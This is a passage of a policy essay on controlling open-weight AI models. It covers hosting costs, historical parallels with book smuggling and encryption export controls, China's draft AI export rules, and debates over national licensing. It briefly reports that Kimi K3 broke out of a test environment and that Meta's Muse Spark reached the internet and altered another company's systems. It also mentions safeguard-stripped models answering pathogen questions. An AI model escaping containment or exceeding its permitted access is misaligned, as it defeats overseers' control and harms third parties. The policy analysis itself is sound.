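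Taking down the main page still has some effect, because casual users may not look for another copy and a reputable host may stop offering a model that its developer has withdrawn. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the chain.

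### What it costs to run a large model

Unlike reading a book, running a large model requires accelerators with enough memory to hold its weights, which sets a minimum cost.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in four bits, takes up 500 gigabytes, since there are eight bits in a byte. Kimi K2 is about this size. *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a copy that the software company Red Hat compressed from sixteen bits per weight to four, which cut the memory it needs by about three quarters.

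Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory. Three hold 423 gigabytes, which is too little, so the weights alone need at least four, which hold 564.

In practice four would be very tight. The machine also needs memory for the text it is working on, and that grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Compressed files are also usually larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, because they contain extra scaling numbers for each small block of weights. K3 should take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits a weight, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* gives the download size as about 1.56 terabytes, or 11 per cent more. The same overhead would bring the trillion-weight model to about 557 gigabytes and leave almost no room for anything else.

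Most people who ran such a model would rent eight accelerators, partly because they would have little choice. According to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google rent out H200s only in groups of eight. Jarvislabs, which sells a competing service, puts their price at $10.00 to $10.60 per chip per hour. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) advertises the company's own chips at $3.49 an hour each. CoreWeave charges $50.44 an hour for eight.

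| Equipment | Price per hour | Price per month of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| Four H200s from Hyperbolic | $14 | $10,200 |
| Eight H200s from CoreWeave | $50 | $36,800 |
| Eight H200s from a large cloud company | $80–85 | $58,000–62,000 |
| Sixteen H200s from CoreWeave, for Kimi K3 | $101 | $73,600 |

The last row is based on *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a Hugging Face report by a user who ran K3 on two machines of eight chips each. The weights took up 102.75 gigabytes on each chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, so sixteen is closer to the minimum needed to run the model than to a sensible number for a business with many customers.

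Customers may also have trouble finding chips at these prices. SemiAnalysis reported that hourly accelerator rentals had sold out in early 2026, and that the one-year rental price of an H100 had risen by almost 40 per cent in five months.

An ordinary user avoids all this by paying a host, which spreads the cost of its machines over thousands of customers. The expense of hardware therefore mostly pushes people towards companies that a government can regulate, rather than keeping them away from large models. It gives less protection against a determined group with money. The attack that CrowdStrike described lasted eleven days, and renting eight H200s from CoreWeave for that long would cost about $13,300. An intelligence service could easily afford that, and some criminal gangs could afford it too.

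### A laptop and a smuggled book

A small model has none of these costs. Eight billion weights at four bits each take up 4 gigabytes, which fits easily on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The download takes five or six minutes on a home connection. If the laptop draws 60 watts and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of use costs just over a cent.

The reader of a smuggled book paid once. The twenty-sheet volume cost 15 to 20 sous in Switzerland, and a Paris edition of the same length would have cost 40 to 60 sous at the prices in the memorandum to the French ministry. If the smuggler and the bookseller together doubled the Swiss price, the reader paid 30 to 40 sous for an unbound copy, or one to two days' wages for a Paris labourer, who earned about 20 to 30 sous a day. Seriously forbidden titles probably cost more because their sellers ran a greater risk.

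| | Smuggled volume | Small model on a laptop | Trillion-weight model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the copy | 30–40 sous | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equipment | None | A laptop, which the user may already own | At least four accelerators |
| Cost of 100 hours' use | Nothing more | About $1.20 | $1,400 or more |

The buyer of the book could lend it to friends, who would also read it for free. Much the same is true of the laptop user, and nobody else needs to know about either of them. Only the person renting a large model has to keep paying, and the rental company will usually want an account and a means of payment.

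A rule restricting small models would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban on books, and probably much harder. The cost of hardware gives a government some help in restricting only the largest models, and even that help can shrink. Next year, a model with 8 billion weights may be able to do what takes 100 billion now, and a restriction that relied on expensive hardware would then stop working even if nobody had broken it.

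### How models age

Publishers went on reprinting *Candide* for decades, and Besançon's booksellers sold a Catholic prayer manual by the thousand long after it first appeared. Models lose their appeal much sooner; K3.1 Pro followed K3 in just over three months. The closest equivalent in the book trade was the Amsterdam news-sheet, which was worth smuggling only while the news was fresh.

AI models become outdated, which helps a state that wants to limit the advantage they provide. In July 2026 an American government evaluator judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Without new releases, copies already in circulation would soon fall further behind, so a government that can't recall them may still gain something by delaying the next model.

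An old model can still do everything it could do when it was released. It may become less useful to hackers as companies repair the weaknesses it can find, but instructions for making a pathogen would not go out of date in that way. If a model could give real help with making one, the release of better models would not solve the problem for a government that wanted nobody to have that ability.

### Encryption under export control

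Governments have already tried to control encryption software, a digital product that people could copy for free. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the 1990s. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

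Until 1996, the United States kept encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits on its Munitions List, and the State Department controlled their export, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains. The Clinton administration then moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could export some 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to develop "recovery" features that would let an authorised person obtain the key.

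Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, so companies often made two versions of a program. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days, using spare time on his institution's computers.

### PGP on paper

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") and gave it away in June 1991. Someone posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge him with illegal export, then dropped the case in January 1996. By then, people all over the world were using PGP.

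The controls applied to software, but the government did not stop anyone from exporting printed books. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 as a set of books of more than 6,000 pages, with checksums printed alongside the code so that misread characters could be found. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. The work took them more than 1,000 hours and produced a legal foreign copy that anyone could download.

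Because of the rule, PGP 5.0 had to leave the country as printed pages instead of a file, but this delayed it by only a matter of months.

Nobody could export a large model in print. At one printed character per four-bit weight and 5,000 characters per page, a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages. If a country banned the export of weights but exempted print, the exemption would therefore be of little use. The page count wouldn't matter otherwise, because a developer who is free to publish the file doesn't need paper.

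### The court cases

Three Americans challenged the encryption controls as a restriction on speech.

In 1994, the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. The department said export controls didn't cover the book, but then refused to let him export a disk with the same code. A judge dismissed his lawsuit in 1996, and an appeals court sent it back to be reconsidered after the rules moved to the Commerce Department.

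Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges decided by two votes to one that source code could be protected speech and that the government could not make him get a licence before publishing it. American judges are particularly suspicious of prior licensing, partly because of the English press licensing system that lapsed in 1695. The court later withdrew the Bernstein decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

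Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost at first, but in April 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. It returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

None of the three cases reached the Supreme Court, which weakens their support for a right to publish weights. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case they are.

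### Counting foreign encryption

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, surveyed what was available by sending a request for information to specialist mailing lists and searching trade magazines and the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used one of the stronger encryption methods then available.

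Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study. The products were real, but the study counted a specialist program with fifty customers the same as one with a million, so its list doesn't show how many people used them.

Hoffman and colleagues also cite evidence of lost trade. Brokat, a German company, began by selling online banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking and an office in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but the export control had helped it win customers who then bought other things.

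By contrast, a 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, although foreign products labelled as strong could win customers who could not check the label. The study also found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software. The agencies had their own policy to defend, but the two studies are compatible, because foreign products could be easy to find while most people went on using American programs with weak encryption.

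*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count and found 865 products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. It found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list.

Both counts are minimums and relied partly on readers' suggestions, so the totals are a poor measure of growth. The foreign share did rise, from about 41 per cent in 1997 to 63 per cent in 2016. But the American controls were much looser for most of that time, so they can't be the main explanation. Computer science and free libraries of encryption code had also spread.

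Schneier and colleagues conclude from the 1999 survey that export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. That may be true of availability, but the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called the controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. Campaigners are unlikely to have fought so hard against rules that had no effect.

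The best explanation is that the controls worked on people who used whatever software came with their computer and failed on people who looked for alternatives. Schneier and colleagues make a similar distinction about a later proposal to make companies build in police access. They expected it to catch criminals too careless or lazy to switch products, while clever ones would use foreign software.

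Their survey also has a good example of a program that outlived its developers' decision to end it. TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the disk-encryption program in 2014, but at least three successors based on its code were available in 2016, from France, Germany and Tanzania.

### The relaxation of the rules

The administration announced a new policy on 16 September 1999 and published the regulations on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export strong encryption to most private customers after a government review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes three parts to the policy: a review before sale, reports after export, and a licence for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

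The encryption controls shrank a great deal, but the government kept the parts aimed at the customers it worried about most. *the crypto wars are back this time over ai models*, a blog post about the Fable directive by the security company Corgea, overstates the change by saying that the controls "collapsed".

Several pressures on the encryption export rules came together in 1999. Bernstein had won his appeal in May. Industry was complaining about lost sales, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill to loosen the rules, although it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Hoffman and colleagues presented their survey to Congress in June. *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, from George Washington University, which produced the survey, says the project arguably led to changes in the rules. Nobody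 can separate the effect of foreign supply from the effects of the lawsuits and lobbying.

### How far encryption resembles AI models

Encryption software was as easy to copy as model weights are, and far easier to make. The mathematics was in published papers, and one good programmer could write a useful product. In 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code with the encryption removed, as the export rules required, and a group in Australia put strong encryption back within a day. Encryption software also ran on any computer. To stop foreign supply, the American government would have needed the cooperation of 35 countries in 1999 and 54 by 2016.

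The largest AI models lack two of those three advantages. Few companies can train one, and a user needs expensive machines to run it. So the failure to contain encryption is good evidence that a government can't retrieve a file, but much weaker evidence that it can't limit the supply of new frontier models.

Small models are a closer match. They run on a laptop, and far more people can make one, as Stanford's cheap Alpaca project showed. But even Alpaca started from weights that Meta had paid to train.

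The usefulness of a control that some people can evade also depends on its purpose. Encryption rules helped an intelligence agency read ordinary foreign messages as long as many people kept using weak browsers, even if the most careful targets used PGP. A control on a model that could help make a pathogen would have to stop people willing to look for an alternative, and the encryption rules failed to stop such people.

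## Can the country where a model is made close the route?

No government can recall a model once its developer has published it, but the developer's home government can stop it from publishing the next one. For most of the leading open-weight models, that government is China's. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the Chinese government certainly has this power, and concludes that officials had found the risk acceptable when DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released with their weights.

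### Why China has favoured open weights

Chinese developers are short of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as America. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, hosts elsewhere supply the machines to run the model, and outside developers improve it at their own expense.

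Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang estimates that matching one Nvidia chip takes four from Huawei. Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to a model much more easily if they have its weights.

Beijing also wants other countries to use Chinese technology. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, in July. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that take the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. The companies publish their models to win trust. A product director at Zhipu (Z.ai) said that Americans would not use a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to make its models open to enter their market.

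A ministry, a bank or the army can run an open-weight model offline in its own country, on secret data. These users don't have to worry that a foreign provider will withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

### What pulls the other way

Someone could use a Chinese open-weight model to launch a cyberattack on China. Webster thought in August that this threat, or proof that a model could help make a pathogen, might lead Beijing to restrict releases. He thought dissidents' use of the models was a less likely reason, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. Beijing could also wait, because American models are usually ahead and any new danger would probably show up in them first.

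A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, since few people can run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. The engineer underestimates small groups with money, which can rent enough chips for a short attack.

Chinese scholars have been discussing a compromise. At a meeting convened by a division of China's supreme court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules: developers would file a notice for basic models, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and models relevant to national security would mostly stay closed. By early July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

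Some companies keep models closed for commercial reasons. ByteDance has not published the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, then released those of its largest Qwen 3.8 model and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can serve users itself and sell them other products.

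### What is already in force

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by a Beijing law firm, China would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

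These bans and licences are only a draft, but the announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also introduced a registration requirement that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any listed technology, even if the export had already begun. This applies when it sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner.

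Registration under the announcement gives officials advance notice of who will receive the technology and what for but, unlike licensing, does not require the ministry's consent. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) points out that no earlier draft of the catalogue came with a duty to register, and suggests that the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

It isn't entirely clear when an open release counts as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have registered as a precaution. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that both had registered and then completed open releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. The people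 running the account had a reason to reassure foreign customers, but Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November, so the duty to register hasn't halted releases.

### Which models would need a licence

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and design, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
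- It has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights).
- It has "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use.

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, names four released models that pass the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

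No Chinese model is thought to meet the computing test. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which reduces the calculation needed to train it. By the rule of thumb of six calculations per active weight per token, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold, roughly ten times what Moonshot reportedly used for K2.5.

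The size test therefore matters more for now, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with just under two trillion parameters. The test will cover more models if companies keep making them larger. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. A heavily used model could qualify even if it is fairly weak, so the test might cover DeepSeek, whose models all have fewer than two trillion parameters. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export. A company with a smaller model could therefore wait a few months for newer models to push it out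 of the top ten.

Under a separate test based on training data, China would ban the export of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive official category, and require export licenses for those trained on the less sensitive "important data", with some exceptions.

### Online services, public files and the easy licence

Whether a company needs a licence would also depend on how it supplies the model. The following rules for large models in the licensed category come from Akin's account and the commerce ministry's answers to questions about the draft, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

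| How someone abroad gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's website, app or other online service | Not an export |
| As a small version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant on filing |
| Through the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, also easy to get |
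| As weights delivered privately to a foreign customer or host | Ordinary licence |

In June, the US government treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable as an export, even though they never received the weights. China has taken the opposite position on online services, where its test is whether the technology itself leaves the country.

The draft excludes public technology, so it would not cover K3, even though K3 passes the size test. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

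If the easy licence works as promised, the draft would barely restrict open releases and could even favour them. A company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to a single American cloud provider, but would get permission almost automatically to publish them for everyone. However, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Officials may still be able to refuse a licence that is meant to be granted on filing.

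The easy licence also would not cover anything on the banned list. That list includes AI tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if the tools are good enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems.

The ministry promised extra help with some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It could favour those members when a company delivers weights privately, but not when the company posts the weights online, where people in any country can download them.

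### After comments closed

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The commerce ministry announced new export controls on 30 November, but they covered legged robots, according to HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026). There was no sign of a final AI catalogue by then, and companies must keep registering until one takes effect.

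### What the companies did

Some Chinese developers became more cautious that autumn. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, so users could not download the full version. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The article gives no test results, so the size of these reductions is unknown.

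Developers could make such a reduction by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but said no method could remove the risk completely. Leaving the material out should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, since a user would have to teach the model the material, not just get it to answer.

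Ding and Anderson present the changes as following the government's proposal, but they don't quote any company giving the draft as its reason.

The draft plausibly helps explain the cyber reductions. A developer that planned an open release had good reason to remove an ability that might put its model on the banned list. The companies also had advance notice, because officials had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading developers, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Infobae dates K3.1 Pro's launch to October, which would have left Moonshot little time to retrain it in response to the announcement alone.

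There were other reasons for caution. British testers had found that K3 lacked cyber safeguards after it broke out of their test environment, CrowdStrike had reported that hackers were using a DeepSeek model, and Washington was threatening sanctions. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

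The draft is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision, because it promises an easy licence for open releases and Alibaba had already withheld the weights of some of its best models. Webster thinks Alibaba withheld those weights for business reasons. The exemption for online services may have made withholding weights a little more attractive.

### What a receiving state can do

A foreign government that wants China to restrict releases can negotiate. The draft appeared while the United States and China were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Chinese ministry said it was willing to work with other countries to address the spread of dangerous AI technology. But neither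 government has announced an agreement to limit open-weight releases. A warning after an incident could help the other country defend itself, but it would come too late to withdraw the model.

The United States can also threaten the developers with sanctions. That should worry companies that want to sell abroad, such as Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Ostervald's firm in Neuchâtel was easy to frighten for the same reason. A Chinese developer with few foreign customers has less to lose.

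The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to American chips targets the production of models. Beijing threatened countermeasures just before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Restricting access to chips may delay Chinese models, but it also gives Beijing a stronger reason to publish them, because companies with fewer chips have a greater need for others to host their models.

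### When hosts act

Geneva and the Dutch Republic acted quickly against books that threatened their own interests and much more slowly against books that only offended France. China's draft follows a similar pattern. Its AI bans concern sensitive Chinese data and attacks on infrastructure, defence and government. Developers could export a powerful general-purpose model with a licence that is easy to get. Beijing has no more reason to protect American developers from cheap competition than Geneva's councillors had to protect the Paris publishers of the *Encyclopédie*.

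The country where a model is made and the countries that receive it have more shared interest in preventing cyberattacks than their counterparts had in suppressing libels. A pamphlet about Louis XV's mistress did no harm in Geneva, but a model that can break into American government systems can probably break into Chinese ones too. A Chinese developer that removes this ability to protect China therefore also makes other countries safer.

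However, an export ban does not take the ability away from people in China. If the Vapor Panda hackers work there, they could still use a domestic model with full offensive abilities.

### Would France fill the gap?

If China did stop its companies from publishing weights, France could replace it as a source of open models. The Paris company Mistral publishes weights and, unlike its Chinese rivals, can buy the best American chips. Shivam reports that in March 2026 Nvidia brought Mistral, the Indian company Sarvam and several American developers together in the Nemotron Coalition, which shares data, research and computing power to build open frontier models. Nvidia profits from such models because the people who run them need chips.

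France would also have reasons to protect its supplier, Mistral. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that makers of general-purpose models should mostly regulate themselves. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules too, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, was a former French junior minister for digital affairs. In Hennin's Geneva, councillors similarly had money in the book trade. But Mistral is subject to the AI Act and has its offices in the EU, so the European Commission could enforce an order against it far more easily than against Moonshot. For an American regulator, Mistral would still be an offshore supplier.

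Mistral would have to catch up, because its Mistral Large 3, published in December 2025, has 675 billion weights, about a quarter as many as K3. This would hardly matter for most ordinary work, because people could keep using copies of K3 or choose from the many smaller models that American and European developers already publish. But users who wanted an open model close to the best closed ones would probably have to wait longer than they do now, at least until Mistral or another developer had paid for a much larger training run.

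## Does foreign supply make a national AI licence pointless?

As long as developers in China, France or elsewhere can publish their weights, a government that licenses AI models at home has to expect foreign models to replace some domestic ones. How much this matters depends on what the government wants to prevent and on the rule it uses. People who argue about foreign supply often have different rules in mind. Some are attacking a ban on publishing American weights or an export control on closed models, while others are defending a safety test for every model on the market.

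### The case that it does

The industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is the best-known warning against broad limits on open models. It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, and more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would "drive innovation overseas". They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses.

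Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so free models did not threaten their main business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, joined later, but Anthropic did not.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington shows that access to an American model can end overnight, foreign governments and businesses look for alternatives, and the easiest ones to get are Chinese. They cite OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic among the top models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in 2026. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, and nearly all of that growth came before June 2026, when the United States first put an export control on a particular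 model. Low prices probably explain more of the growth than American restrictions do.

The same reasoning applies to American open-weight models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a frontier model. If American developers had to stop publishing their models, these users would build on Chinese ones, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The White House official Michael Kratsios had similarly said in August 2025 that America needed to offer the best open models for export (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025)).

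More worryingly, a restriction may make people less safe. Vinicius Santana Gomes's 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* (unrelated to the LessWrong post of that name) argues that restricting access without offering a governed alternative may push people into unsupervised settings and so move the risk without reducing it. For example, when someone switches from a closed service to a downloaded foreign model, no developer monitors their use any longer. The Tech Policy Press article *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* similarly warns of "jurisdictional arbitrage" (moving to wherever the rules are loosest) and of governments knowing less about where models go.

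None of these writers wants AI left unregulated. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it a fallacy that domestic regulation would give China the lead, since Chinese officials review every public model before its launch and the industry there still moves fast. Gomes wants safeguards built into chips and an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The signatories of the industry letter accept protections against demonstrated harms. Their arguments work well against a rule that removes an American product and leaves its foreign rival available, but are much weaker against a licence that most developers could get and that foreign models would also need.

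### The case that it doesn't

MacCarthy proposes requiring every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with safety rules before it can enter the American market. A developer would then gain little by working abroad.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no sense in requiring tests of version 1.1 but exempting version 1.2 just because people will be able to download it.

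The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer would have worked. He replies to the objection that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and intervene.

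A better answer is to test the model as an attacker would use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing how much harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers need a different margin of safety for these models, because they lose most of their safeguards on release. Özcan and colleagues would use the results to decide how openly a developer may release a model, so a licence could permit limited release as well as full publication or none.

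A model that was refused a licence would still be available abroad. MacCarthy answers that governments ban many things that some people still get, including guns, pirated copies and images of child abuse. Pirated copies and abuse images are the better comparisons because, like models, they are files that can be copied for free. Copyright law hasn't ended piracy, but most large companies pay for their software. MacCarthy expects a banned model to become similarly unattractive to ordinary businesses, since they would have to get it from the same places as stolen credit cards.

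Whether a national licence can restrict foreign models depends on regulating the companies that distribute and host them. Khawam says that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, and hosts are an obvious candidate. Even critics of chip controls at the International Center for Law & Economics argue in *You Can't Export Control the Future* that cloud services and identity systems deserve more attention, because people mostly use AI through them. By September 2026, the US government was reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare.

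Controlling downloads would be more burdensome because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. According to another Just Security article, these checks would defeat the purpose of open access. The article recommends judging each model separately instead of restricting all of them. A rule on hosting a few models that failed assessment would not affect most downloads.

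### Would only an agreement work?

MacCarthy wants an agreement with China to supplement national rules. A stronger view is that those rules achieve little until the producing states agree. Gomes comes closest to this view when he says that effective governance will probably need an international institution. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

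An agreement on AI models would need far fewer members than one on encryption software, since China and the United States make most of the leading models. China's draft export rules would also give it the legal means to take part. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing wants others to know it can cut off supply, but isn't doing so. MacCarthy adds that the two governments already cooperate against child-abuse networks and online scam centres.

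Breaches of the agreement would be easy to detect, but only once it was too late to recall the weights. The agreement would also give countries outside it a reason to stay out, since their developers could win the users whom developers in member countries were turning away.

National rules could help bring about an agreement by giving a state something to offer in negotiations. MacCarthy argues that if the United States exempts open models from its safety reviews, it gives up something it could offer China in return for cooperation.

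### How much a rule removes

These positions partly depend on a number that nobody has measured: how much of the restricted supply foreign models would replace. Suppose a rule removes a share *e* of domestic supply, and foreign models replace a share *s* of what it removed. The net cut in supply is

*e*(1 − *s*).

As an illustration, suppose the rule ends 90 per cent of domestic use (*e* = 0.9) and foreign models replace 80 per cent of what is lost (*s* = 0.8). Of every 100 units of use before the rule, 10 stay with domestic models and 72 move to foreign ones. Total use falls by 18 per cent.

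Domestic developers lose 90 units of business to achieve that reduction of 18, or five units for each one. The ratio gets worse quickly as foreign models replace more:

| Share replaced (*s*), with *e* = 0.9 | Net cut | Domestic use lost for each unit of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 20 |

The industry's complaint is about the last column. A government trying to limit wide circulation should care more about the net cut, and might reasonably accept a cut of 18 per cent if the harm was serious and little business was lost.

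The share of restricted supply that foreign models replace will vary with the task, from nearly all for sorting email to much less for work that needs the newest abilities. That share could also rise over time as foreign developers expand to meet the unmet demand, so a rule's early results may look better than its later ones.

MacCarthy's proposal would lower *s*. If American hosts would have provided half of the replacement supply and the rule stops them, *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the net cut rises to 54 per cent. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of those customers would find a host abroad or run the model themselves. An international agreement could bring *s* close to zero if every capable developer stayed within it. But one release can serve everyone, so a single capable developer outside the agreement could push *s* most of the way back up.

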